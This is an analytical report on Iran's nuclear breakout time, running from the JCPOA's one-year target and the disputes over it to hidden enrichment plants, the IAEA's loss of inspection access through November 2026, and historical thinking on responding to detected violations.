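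Uranium makes up about 68 per cent of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 300 kg of the gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Iran would use this first, because it is already partly enriched, and then continue with natural uranium. With 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste throughout, one SQ requires:

| | Feed | Product at 90% | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted stock | 203 kg | 7.6 kg | 525 SWU |
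| Natural uranium | 4,400 kg | 20.2 kg | 3,890 SWU |
| Total | | 27.8 kg | 4,415 SWU |

breakout time = 4,415 ÷ 4,554 = 0.97 years, or 11.6 months

Officials put the breakout time at a year or slightly more. The small difference may come from the arrangement of centrifuges at Natanz. According to *Uranium*, the official estimate assumed the existing arrangement, which was poorly suited to making weapon-grade uranium.

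The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what each limit contributed. With 9,000 working IR-1s and plenty of 3.67 per cent uranium, Iran would have needed about 1.9 months to break out if its waste contained 1 per cent uranium-235. Cutting the machines to 5,060 alone would have raised this to 3.4 months, while cutting the stock to 300 kg alone would have raised it to 6.5 months. The stock limit therefore added more time, but the deal needed both limits to reach a year.

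The 3.67 per cent ceiling was equally necessary. If the same 300 kg of gas had been enriched to 20 per cent, it would have contained more than enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and the permitted centrifuges could have finished the enrichment in three weeks.

Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions matter most:

| Change | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 months |
| Each IR-1 does 0.66 SWU a year | 15.9 months |
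| Each IR-1 does 1.0 SWU a year | 10.5 months |
| Each IR-1 does 1.3 SWU a year | 8.1 months |
| No enriched stock | 14.1 months |
| 1,000 kg of 3.67% gas instead of 300 kg | 5.8 months |
| 0.4% uranium-235 left in the waste | 10.4 months |
| 16 kg of weapon-grade uranium is enough for a bomb | 5.6 months |
| 13 kg is enough | 4.1 months |
| Iran reinstalls 1,000 IR-2m machines over the first two months | 6.9 months |
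| Iran reinstalls 500 IR-1s every month | 8.3 months |

Iran's own figure for the IR-1 was 0.66 SWU. The highest figure, 1.3, comes from a 2014 remark by Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, that the machines yielded less than 2 SWU. He was apparently counting the weight of the gas rather than of the uranium, so 1.3 is an upper limit. Heinonen and Henderson used it to argue that the real breakout time could be seven or eight months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* (2015) defends a figure of about 1 SWU, arguing that Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and had no reason to hold its machines back for eight years. This argument is more convincing, and IAEA data also show IR-1s only occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more.

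Iran could break the limit on uranium more easily than the limit on centrifuges, because it only had to keep the uranium it made, whereas it would have to install extra centrifuges in front of inspectors. In testimony to the US Senate, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) estimated that the permitted centrifuges would produce about 100 kg of 3.67 per cent gas every month, a third of the whole allowance. Iran would have to keep diluting it, selling it abroad or pausing production. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* (2016), Heinonen warned that if Iran kept the surplus, breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months. On the figures above, that fall would take about seven months, but he was right about this weakness.

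FPRI had raised this before the deal was finished. It predicted that Iran might begin a breakout by claiming a delayed shipment or technical trouble at a conversion plant, and that Iran's stock would be well over the limit before anyone could be sure of its intentions.

### The dispute over stored centrifuges

In June 2015, Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in The New York Times that the true breakout time under the deal would be about three months. Allison and Samore attacked the article, and he replied in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. Kuperman agreed that Obama's assumptions led to a year, but thought them too optimistic. He reduced the year in three steps:

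- from twelve months to six, because 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium would be enough for a bomb instead of 27 kg
- from six months to four, because Iran could turn a sixth of its solid 20 per cent uranium back into gas
- from four months to three, because Iran could reinstall its 1,000 stored IR-2m machines in the first two months and nearly double its capacity

The 13 kg comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council's estimates for a low-skilled bomb-maker. Brookings replied that a government taking such a risk for its first bomb would want to be sure it worked, so it would not try to use as little uranium as possible. That seems likely, though it is a judgement about the government's caution rather than about physics. If Kuperman was right about the amount, halving the breakout time did not reduce it enough. The permitted stock would supply more than half of the uranium for a 13 kg bomb,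 and breakout would take about four months.

His second step became much weaker a week after he published it, because the deal's final text counted enriched uranium in every chemical form, including scrap, towards the 300 kg limit. The text exempted finished fuel, but Iran also agreed that for 15 years it would not build or operate a plant for converting fuel back into gas.

His strongest argument concerns the stored machines. According to Brookings, the administration expected installation to take considerable time, since centrifuges have to be balanced and brought up to speed, and rushing tends to destroy them. Iran's fastest pace had been about 11,000 machines in the two years from November 2011 to November 2013, so it could hardly reinstall 13,000 or 14,000 in a few months.

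But Iran did not need them all. If it reinstalled IR-1s at its past rate of about 500 a month, breakout would take a little over eight months, or about seven if it began with the 1,000 IR-2m machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) also gives seven months, and describes reinstallation of the IR-2m as likely in a breakout. Salehi claimed in 2016 that Iran could restore its full former capacity within 45 days, which Heinonen found plausible. If so, breakout would take about four months. But Iran would have to install machines some 15 times as fast as in its best year, so the claim seems exaggerated, even with the pipes and electronics ready in storage.

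Both replies to Kuperman also pointed out that inspectors would notice immediately if Iran moved the machines. He answered that he was describing an open breakout, in which Iran would have expelled the inspectors anyway. His answer is correct, because detection does not slow the centrifuges. But if cameras on the storage hall reveal the breakout in its first days, other governments have nearly all of the seven months to respond.

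Kuperman wanted Iran's old IR-1 centrifuges destroyed. Brookings thought this would be a serious mistake, because Iran would then demand factories to make replacements for machines that broke down. Legitimate production on that scale would make it harder to spot the parts and materials going to a secret plant. With thousands of spares in storage, Iran had little excuse to make new ones.

Kuperman concluded that the deal would improve breakout time very little, since breakout time was already about three months. He was comparing a post-deal estimate based on his assumptions with a pre-deal estimate based on the administration's. If 13 kg is enough for a bomb and Iran could use every centrifuge it had installed, its breakout time before the deal was about 11 days plus set-up time. An increase from 11 days to three months is proportionally larger than the one Obama claimed.

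### What would happen when the limits expired

Obama identified a different weakness. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* quotes him as saying in 2015 that by years 13 to 15 of the deal, with advanced centrifuges running, breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero".

Iran's plans for those years were in a separate document, which the governments involved kept secret until the Associated Press obtained it in 2016. From year 11, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines. By the end of year 13 it would also have one full cascade each of the more advanced IR-6 and IR-8. The Institute for Science and International Security put the total enrichment capacity at 14,567 SWU a year, about three times what was allowed in the first decade, and so divided the twelve-month breakout time by three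 to get four months. The leaked plan contradicts the Arms Control Association's earlier statement that the limits for years 11 to 13 would keep capacity the same.

Other estimates varied with how quickly the authors expected Iran to build:

| Who made the estimate | When | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Science and International Security | End of year 13 | 4 months |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | From year 13 | About 10 weeks |
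| Contributors to *Uranium* | Year 15 | 2 to 3 months, or a few weeks |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | Year 16 | Less than 3 weeks |
| Albright | After year 15 | Possibly days |

Obama was therefore too pessimistic about year 13 but roughly right about the years after 15. Until year 15, the limits on Iran's uranium stock and enrichment level still applied, so Iran would have had to start a breakout mostly from natural uranium, however good its centrifuges were. Iran eventually wanted a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year. At that capacity, a breakout would take 16 days with the 300 kg limit in place, and five days if Iran had as much 3.67 per cent enriched uranium as it wanted. Starting with uranium enriched above that level would take less time still.

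Albright told the Senate that once the deal's limits expired, Iran might produce enough nuclear material for its first one or two bombs before inspectors found out. Some inspection rights would continue after that, but they would be of little help against a breakout that Iran could complete between two inspections.

The expiry dates were a flaw in a deal meant to provide time for a response. Whether they were a reason to reject it depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Uranium* argued that without the agreement Iran could expand faster and might cut its breakout time to weeks or days much sooner. Supporters could also point out that ten years was longer than any previous restraint on Iran's centrifuges. Albright answered that the deal was a retreat, because the European governments had originally sought a ten-year suspension of the centrifuge programme. He added that the United States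 might have less influence over Iran in ten years than it had in 2015. The ten-year limits would have ended in January 2026 and the fifteen-year limits in January 2031, but the deal broke down long before either date.

### From a year to less than a week

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began abandoning them one at a time in May 2019. It announced each step to the IAEA and said it would reverse the steps if the other parties delivered the promised sanctions relief.

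| Date | Estimated breakout time | Whose estimate | Uranium behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 2 to 3 months | Arms Control Association | 7,150 kg of low-enriched gas, 196 kg of gas near 20% |
| Mid-2015 | 2 to 3 months | US intelligence | About 7,600 kg of low-enriched gas |
| January 2016 | About 12 months | Obama administration | Up to 300 kg of gas at 3.67% |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | US Director of National Intelligence | Up to 300 kg of gas at 3.67% |
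| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association | 1,088 kg enriched to between 2% and 4.5% |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | US State Department official | 182 kg at 20%, 33 kg at 60% |
| February 2025 | Less than 1 week | Albright and colleagues | 274.8 kg at 60% |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | US Defense Intelligence Agency | 408.6 kg at 60% |

The estimated breakout time fell between 2019 and 2020 almost entirely because Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium had grown. Iran was running about 6,100 IR-1s and only a few hundred advanced centrifuges, but it now had enough low-enriched uranium to produce the material for a bomb without starting from natural uranium. If the whole stock had been at 3.67 per cent, those IR-1s would have needed just under three months, close to the bottom of the published range.

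By 2022 Iran had also enriched uranium to 20 and 60 per cent. JINSA, a Washington think tank, counted about 7,600 working centrifuges that February, with the combined capacity of roughly 13,700 IR-1s (JINSA 2022). At that capacity, Iran could have turned the 20 per cent uranium alone into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in about eight days.

More centrifuges and more enriched uranium both shortened breakout time, but the uranium shortened it more. If Iran had expanded its enrichment capacity to the 43,800 SWU a year it had in early 2025 while keeping to the old limit on its uranium stock, a breakout would have taken about 37 days. If it had acquired its 60 per cent enriched uranium but had only the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, a breakout would have taken five days. Iran used the additional centrifuges to build up the stock, so the two effects are hard to separate.

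By 2022, returning to the original limits would no longer have restored a one-year breakout time. JINSA estimated that if Iran stored its advanced machines under a revived deal, it could reinstall them and break out in about six and a half months. Iran would have been storing almost twice as many advanced machines as the roughly 1,000 IR-2m machines it stored in 2015, some of them more powerful, and its engineers would have kept their experience of building and running them. JINSA's estimate counts stored machines, but the original one-year estimate did not, so it is fairer to compare it with the seven months that the Institute for Science and International Security calculated for the 2015 deal. By that comparison, the time needed for a first bomb would have been only slightly shorter, but the time for later bombs would have fallen much more, because every stored machine could have been back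 in use by then.

### What the target achieved while Iran kept to it

Iran carried out the limits that produced the one-year breakout time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, stopped enriching at Fordow and destroyed the core of the Arak reactor. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, judged after two years that Iran was largely keeping to the restrictions while testing how far it could go. The 2016 dispute over surplus uranium was one example of this testing.

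For about three and a half years, Iran was much further from a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium than before. The one-year estimate was fair only if Iran left its spare centrifuges in storage. If Iran brought them back into use, six to eight months is a better estimate, and a government planning a response should have used that figure. That was still enough time to confirm a violation and try something other than an immediate air strike.

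Iran did not attempt a breakout, so the one-year target was never tested, and the estimates cannot show whether the longer breakout time deterred it. US intelligence had judged since 2007 that Iran had the capacity to build a bomb but had not decided to build one. Iran might have behaved the same way with a breakout time of six months.

Reaching the one-year target also took longer than undoing it. Negotiators needed 20 months to agree the final deal, and Iran then spent six months removing equipment. After Iran stopped observing the limits, it cut its breakout time by at least half in about a year, mostly by keeping uranium it would otherwise have diluted or exported. A limit that depended more on having few centrifuges would probably have lasted longer, but Iran had refused to accept one.

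All these figures apply to plants that inspectors knew about. The Arms Control Association notes that US intelligence thought Iran would more likely use secret facilities if it decided to build weapons. A year-long breakout time at Natanz would make secret facilities more attractive, because Iran would have more reason to expect to be caught and stopped at Natanz.

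## Hidden plants and gaps in monitoring

A government that expects inspectors to catch it at a known plant can secretly build another. Analysts use the term "sneak-out" for producing bomb material in secret plants without openly breaking with inspectors. Breakout estimates miss it because they usually add up the capacity of known plants and measure time from an event that outsiders would notice, such as the expulsion of inspectors. A sneak-out starts when the state begins building the plant or first feeds uranium into it, and outsiders may not learn either date until years later.

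Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges. If these were IR-1s doing 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year each, the plant could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium in about two years. With low-enriched uranium from Natanz, it would have taken just under six months, but inspectors at Natanz would probably have noticed that nearly a tonne of uranium was missing.

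Including three years of construction, the slower route takes about five years. This gives other governments plenty of time to respond if someone finds the plant early. If nobody does, the state can finish while the published breakout estimate for its known plants stays the same.

### Four secret plants

| Plant | Start of construction | Public exposure | Years between | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
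| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 | An Iranian opposition group in exile announced it |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006, or 2007 by Iran's account | September 2009 | 2 to 3 | American, British and French intelligence |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | April 2008 | About 7 | Israeli intelligence |
| Enrichment hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | November 2010 | About 1.5 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

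IAEA inspectors found none of the four. The intervals overstate how long the plants stayed hidden from everyone, though, because intelligence agencies can know about a plant well before the public does. When President Obama announced Fordow's existence, American officials said they had been following it for years. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, seven months before the United States published the evidence.

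Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were all discovered before they had made any bomb material. This is mildly encouraging, since construction takes years and gives outsiders time to find a plant. Yongbyon is less encouraging, because North Korean officials told visitors that the hall there held 2,000 centrifuges and was already running. One of the visitors, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, doubted that they could have built it in 18 months without practising somewhere else first. If he was right, North Korea had been enriching uranium, or at least running centrifuges, at another site for longer than the table indicates.

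The table also leaves out plants that nobody has found, so an average of these four intervals would be a poor guide to how long a plant can stay secret.

Some of this secrecy was arguably legal. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state had to hand over the design of a new plant only 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so Iran could build most of Natanz without declaring it. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one, which the IAEA says a state cannot do alone. Iran then relied on the old rule to defend its silence about Fordow.

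The older rule leaves very little time for a response. A state could spend three years building a plant, declare it, and be ready to enrich uranium six months later.

### How soon inspectors can get in

Inspectors who suspect a site need permission to enter it. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site and want to see another building there. In exceptional circumstances, they can give less than two hours' notice. The short notice makes it hard to move heavy equipment or clean a building before they arrive.

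These are notice periods, and the protocol sets no deadline for settling a dispute if the state refuses access. Iran kept inspectors out of one building at the Parchin military complex, where the IAEA suspected past work on nuclear weapons, from 2012 until September 2015. Iran had not brought the protocol into force, so the IAEA had even weaker legal grounds for demanding access.

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) added a deadline for disputed sites. The IAEA would first explain its concern and ask Iran to clarify. If the answer didn't satisfy it, it could request access, and the following limits then applied:

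- 14 days for Iran and the IAEA to agree on access or some other way to settle the matter
- 7 days for the deal's Joint Commission to decide what Iran must do, by a vote of at least five of its eight members
- 3 days for Iran to do it

This adds up to 24 days. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the eight votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision.

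Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, compared the arrangement to giving drug dealers 24 days' notice of a search. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, replied that uranium leaves traces that 24 days of cleaning would not remove.

Earlier and later cases support Moniz on uranium. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, for several months while it renovated the building. The samples they eventually took still contained particles of enriched uranium. In February 2019 inspectors sampled a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, months after Iran had cleared it out, and again found uranium particles.

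But some weapons work involves no uranium. Engineers can test explosives or electronics in an ordinary building and remove everything within a few days. At Lavizan-Shian, another site in Tehran, Iran demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors arrived in June 2004, and the inspectors found no nuclear material in their samples. The critics' objection therefore holds for small workshops, but Moniz was right about an enrichment plant. Supporters of the deal could add that 24 days was much shorter than the three years at Parchin.

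Whether inspectors would get in soon enough to stop a hidden plant is a separate question from whether they would find traces, and it depends on the uranium the country already has. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year does about 330 SWU in 24 days, only 6 per cent of the work needed to make one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium. While Iran kept to the deal's limit on enriched uranium, it could gain little from the delay. Starting with uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the same plant could make enough weapon-grade uranium for five bombs in 24 days. The deadline was suitable for a country a year away from a bomb's worth of material, but it would have been much too long for Iran in 2025.

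Establishing what traces mean can also take years after they are found. Turquzabad was one of several undeclared places that the IAEA wanted Iran to explain. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over these cases in June 2025, more than six years after inspectors took the samples at Turquzabad.

### Continuity of knowledge

A secret enrichment plant needs a supply of uranium and centrifuges. The JCPOA therefore called for the IAEA to monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and its production of rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge parts, for 20 years. If inspectors could account for every rotor Iran made, Iran would have to set up a secret supply line before it could equip a secret plant.

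Counting rotors can show that none are missing only while inspectors keep continuity of knowledge. Suppose cameras show that a workshop has made 1,000 rotors, and inspectors can find all of them in declared plants or stores. If the cameras then stop recording for a year, inspectors can still count the rotors they are shown when they return. But they can't tell how many the workshop made in the meantime, so they can no longer confirm that all of them are accounted for.

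Iran reduced IAEA monitoring in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring under the JCPOA. Cameras kept recording for a while, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would release them only if the other parties lifted sanctions. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised its lack of cooperation, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate.

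Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, so until June 2025 analysts could calculate a sound breakout time for Natanz and Fordow. But they could no longer put a reliable limit on how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere, so the loss of monitoring affected sneak-out estimates four years before it affected breakout estimates.

Both inputs are now missing. The table shows how long it would take to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting set-up, given two possible sizes of hidden plant and three uranium supplies. The IR-6 centrifuge counts assume that each machine provides 6.6 SWU a year, the figure Lincy and Milhollin use.

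| Uranium available | 500 SWU a year (about 76 IR-6s) | 5,000 SWU a year (about 760 IR-6s) |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched to 60% | 45 days | 4.5 days |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| Natural | 10.7 years | 13 months |

If Iran has no working plant, no time can be calculated. Given the intelligence, some of these cases may be much more likely than others, but inspectors cannot currently rule any out.

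### Inspection in Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). The United States joined on 22 June and attacked three nuclear facilities.

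The IAEA stopped its inspections as the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran asked them to leave, but the IAEA's own chronology, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), gives safety as the reason. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

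But inspection did not end completely. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the facilities that the June attacks had not hit. The inspectors had not entered the bombed enrichment plants. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

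In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium gas enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to check the material, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA halted its inspections for a second time.

Since then, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a statement reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 per cent, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). By visiting the plant, inspectors confirm that Iran has not taken the reactor's fuel, but they learn nothing about Iran's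 stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

Wider access looked possible for a few weeks in the summer. On 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum with plans for a final agreement on the enriched uranium, including dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Grossi said inspections would follow. But Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) also quotes a senior Iranian diplomat as saying Iran had no plan to open the bombed sites and would deal with them only in a final agreement that ended all sanctions. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

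### The report of 13 November 2026

Grossi's report to the Board and the UN Security Council that November (GOV/2026/63) states that the IAEA can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, about ten significant quantities (SQ). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency also cannot account for another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The timeliness goal for detecting the loss of unirradiated highly enriched uranium is one month, but by the date of the report inspectors had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

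Inspectors have never seen the Isfahan enrichment plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the same tunnel complex as the uranium, though one senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown. A plant with centrifuges and 60 per cent uranium nearby would correspond to the top row of the table above. But Iran may not have installed any centrifuges there, and the bombing may have damaged whatever the plant had.

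The report's main finding is that the IAEA is "not able to conclude" that Iran has diverted none of its declared material. This is because inspectors have been unable to check, not because they found uranium in a weapons workshop or an empty container that should have been full. As Tabnak correctly notes in its introduction to the text, the report does not by itself prove that Iran diverted anything.

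The IAEA would have to reach the same finding whether the uranium was lying untouched under rubble, Iran had moved it to protect it from another attack, or Iran was enriching it further in a secret plant. The limited evidence seems to favour the first possibility, at least for much of the stock. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. In June he described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still where it had been before the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That impression is much weaker evidence than a measurement, though, and the February traffic at the tunnel entrance could have been anything from repairs to removal of the uranium.

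The finding has consequences even without evidence of diversion. The Board may refer a state to the Security Council whenever the IAEA cannot rule out diversion, and it had already referred Iran on that ground in September. The rule is sensible because a state could otherwise avoid any penalty for diversion by shutting inspectors out before they found it.

If Iran let inspectors back in, they could settle much of the uncertainty about uranium by finding the containers and measuring their contents. Some uncertainty might remain, because bombing may have burst some containers or buried them beyond reach. One SQ is less than a tenth of the 60 per cent stock, so if Iran said that the attacks had destroyed a tenth of it, inspectors might be unable to tell whether the material was really lost or Iran had hidden enough for a bomb. Centrifuges would be even harder to account for, because the IAEA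 has lacked a complete record of their production since 2021 and has no total to compare with a new count.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran argues that it cannot be expected to apply ordinary safeguards during a war. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports Iran's position that attacks and threats had made normal inspections "materially impracticable". In a letter of 3 November, Iran pointed to Trump's repeated public threats to strike its nuclear facilities again. It also promised to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed.

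Iran worries more specifically that inspections would help an attacker choose targets. The United States sits on the IAEA's Board and would learn what inspectors found. In November it also offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran told other member states that it had no solid guarantee that inspection results would not be used for further attacks, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

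This worry is reasonable. To verify the 60 per cent uranium, inspectors would have to establish where it is and how much there is, which is what a government planning to seize or bury it would most want to know. Grossi's promise covers what his staff disclose, but the Board has asked him to report the uranium's location, so its members would receive some of the sensitive information anyway.

Iran's argument is weaker as a reason for refusing nearly all access. Iran could let inspectors visit less sensitive places first, and Grossi has suggested gradual steps like this. The IAEA also asked several times to visit the Tehran research reactor and a laboratory next to it, both at known locations, but Iran did not let it in. Refusing access is also dangerous for Iran, because governments that cannot check the uranium may assume the worst and attack.

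Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is also weak evidence of its intentions. A government that was secretly making a bomb would keep them out, but one that had left its uranium alone might do the same if it feared an air strike.

The Board met again in the week of 18 November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason for keeping inspectors out. Iran, Russia and China answered that full inspections depended on an end to the attacks and threats, and credible assurances that they would not resume. Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster sympathetic to Iran, reported in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* that the three governments also cited Iran's approval of every scheduled inspection at Bushehr in 2026 as proof of good faith.

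On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to bombed facilities while it refused to condemn the attacks on them. Grossi had already told the Board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, but Iran wants the agency to condemn these attacks in particular. A Qatari official told AFP that by early December talks between the United States and Iran had been deadlocked for several months (Albeu, *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*). Trump said he was no longer seeking a deal.

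## From detection to response

By December 2026, other governments had known for about 18 months that inspectors could not check most of Iran's uranium, and neither sanctions nor a second war had restored the inspectors' access. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had described the general problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "After Detection – What?" Public debate then focused on whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. Iklé thought this covered only half of the problem, because a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" may cheat even if it is sure to be caught.

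A memorandum from the previous year, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), sorted the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. Restoring the old situation would not deter much either, because a violator gains if he escapes detection and, if caught, ends up where he would have been without the treaty. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment has to leave the violator worse off, and it usually hurts the punisher too.

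In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Brad Roberts (2001) found that governments had built many of the mechanisms for responding to violations since 1961, including the Security Council's role as a court of last resort. But he also noticed that a treaty with many members has few natural enforcers. Middle Eastern governments, for example, had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's. A government that would rather not act can also dispute the evidence.

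### Warnings that are hard to read

Evidence of a military nuclear programme is often ambiguous. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, argued with two colleagues in 1979 that the constant activity of a civilian programme can hide a military one. In their view, usable warning time begins only when somebody can reliably tell the two apart. Some responses also need evidence that a government can publish, and publishing it may expose the agent or the intercept that supplied it. The time left for a response can therefore be much shorter than the time since the first suspicious sign.

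*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the IAEA's findings can support collective action because specialists reach them under fixed rules, independently of any one government. But Wohlstetter's greater worry was that a state could get most of the way to a bomb legally, leaving inspectors no violation to report. It could separate plutonium under inspection, test the other parts of a weapon with ordinary explosives, and break no rule until the last few days. He pointed out that in 1947 the United States kept its plutonium bombs in pieces and would have needed several days to assemble one, yet everyone regarded it as a nuclear power. A state with separated plutonium and tested components could be closer to a usable bomb than the United States was then.

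India's case shows that even an unmistakable signal may achieve little. In the mid-1960s, Indians publicly claimed that they could make a bomb in eighteen months, and later in six. In 1974 India exploded a device made with Canadian and American assistance that it had accepted for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. According to Wohlstetter, the State Department denied that India had violated anything except Canada's own interpretation of the terms, and tried to hide the use of American heavy water.

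### The "timely warning" test in American law

Congress reacted to such cases by writing a warning requirement into law. Countries that bought American reactors or fuel generally needed American consent to reprocess the spent fuel. Officials had been giving it "almost as a matter of course", according to a law review article quoted in Greenberg's *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2019). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required officials to determine first that a request would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In making that determination, they had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of any diversion, "well in advance of the time" the country could turn the material into a nuclear explosive.

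The American test is stricter than the IAEA's rule that detection times should roughly match conversion times, because "well in advance" leaves time for a response. A state could turn separated plutonium into weapon components within weeks, so the American test, read literally, would be very hard to meet for reprocessing in any country without nuclear weapons.

The dispute was over whether the Act made timely warning a requirement for approval. At a hearing of the House Subcommittee on International Economic Policy and Trade, its chairman, Jonathan Bingham, said that transfers "must assure" timely warning. But the Act tells officials only to consider it foremost, so they could find the warning inadequate and still approve a request. The executive branch also argued that, in judging timely warning, officials could consider political factors, such as a country's treaty commitments and its relations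 with the United States, as well as how fast the country could make a nuclear explosive.

Senator John Glenn, one of the Act's main sponsors, asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine this reading. GAO's *Comments on Executive Branch Implementation of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act* (1988) called it legally permissible, but added that non-technical factors should not override the need to assess what the recipient country could do. GAO was less concerned about the agreement with Sweden, which did not allow reprocessing or the return of plutonium there. A proposed agreement with Japan allowed both, and gave consent in advance for the agreement's whole life, even for plants that Japan had not yet built. GAO concluded that this agreement failed the timely-warning standard, but it still took effect in 1988.

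Greenberg objects that nobody can judge today how much warning there will be of a diversion in 30 years. He accepts that the courts would defer to the executive branch, but thinks Congress intended a fresh look at each request. The literal reading seems to me to fit the words better, because they compare the warning with the time at which a country *could* make a bomb.

A country's friendliness is a good reason to expect that it will not divert plutonium, but it provides no warning if the country does.

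### From an anomaly to the Security Council

If a state cannot explain an anomaly to the IAEA's satisfaction, the director general reports to the Board. Its 35 member governments can demand specific steps, such as access to a site, and can vote that the state is in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's statute then requires the Board to report the state to the Security Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board has in practice decided for itself how long to wait. Binding sanctions and the authorisation of force each need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

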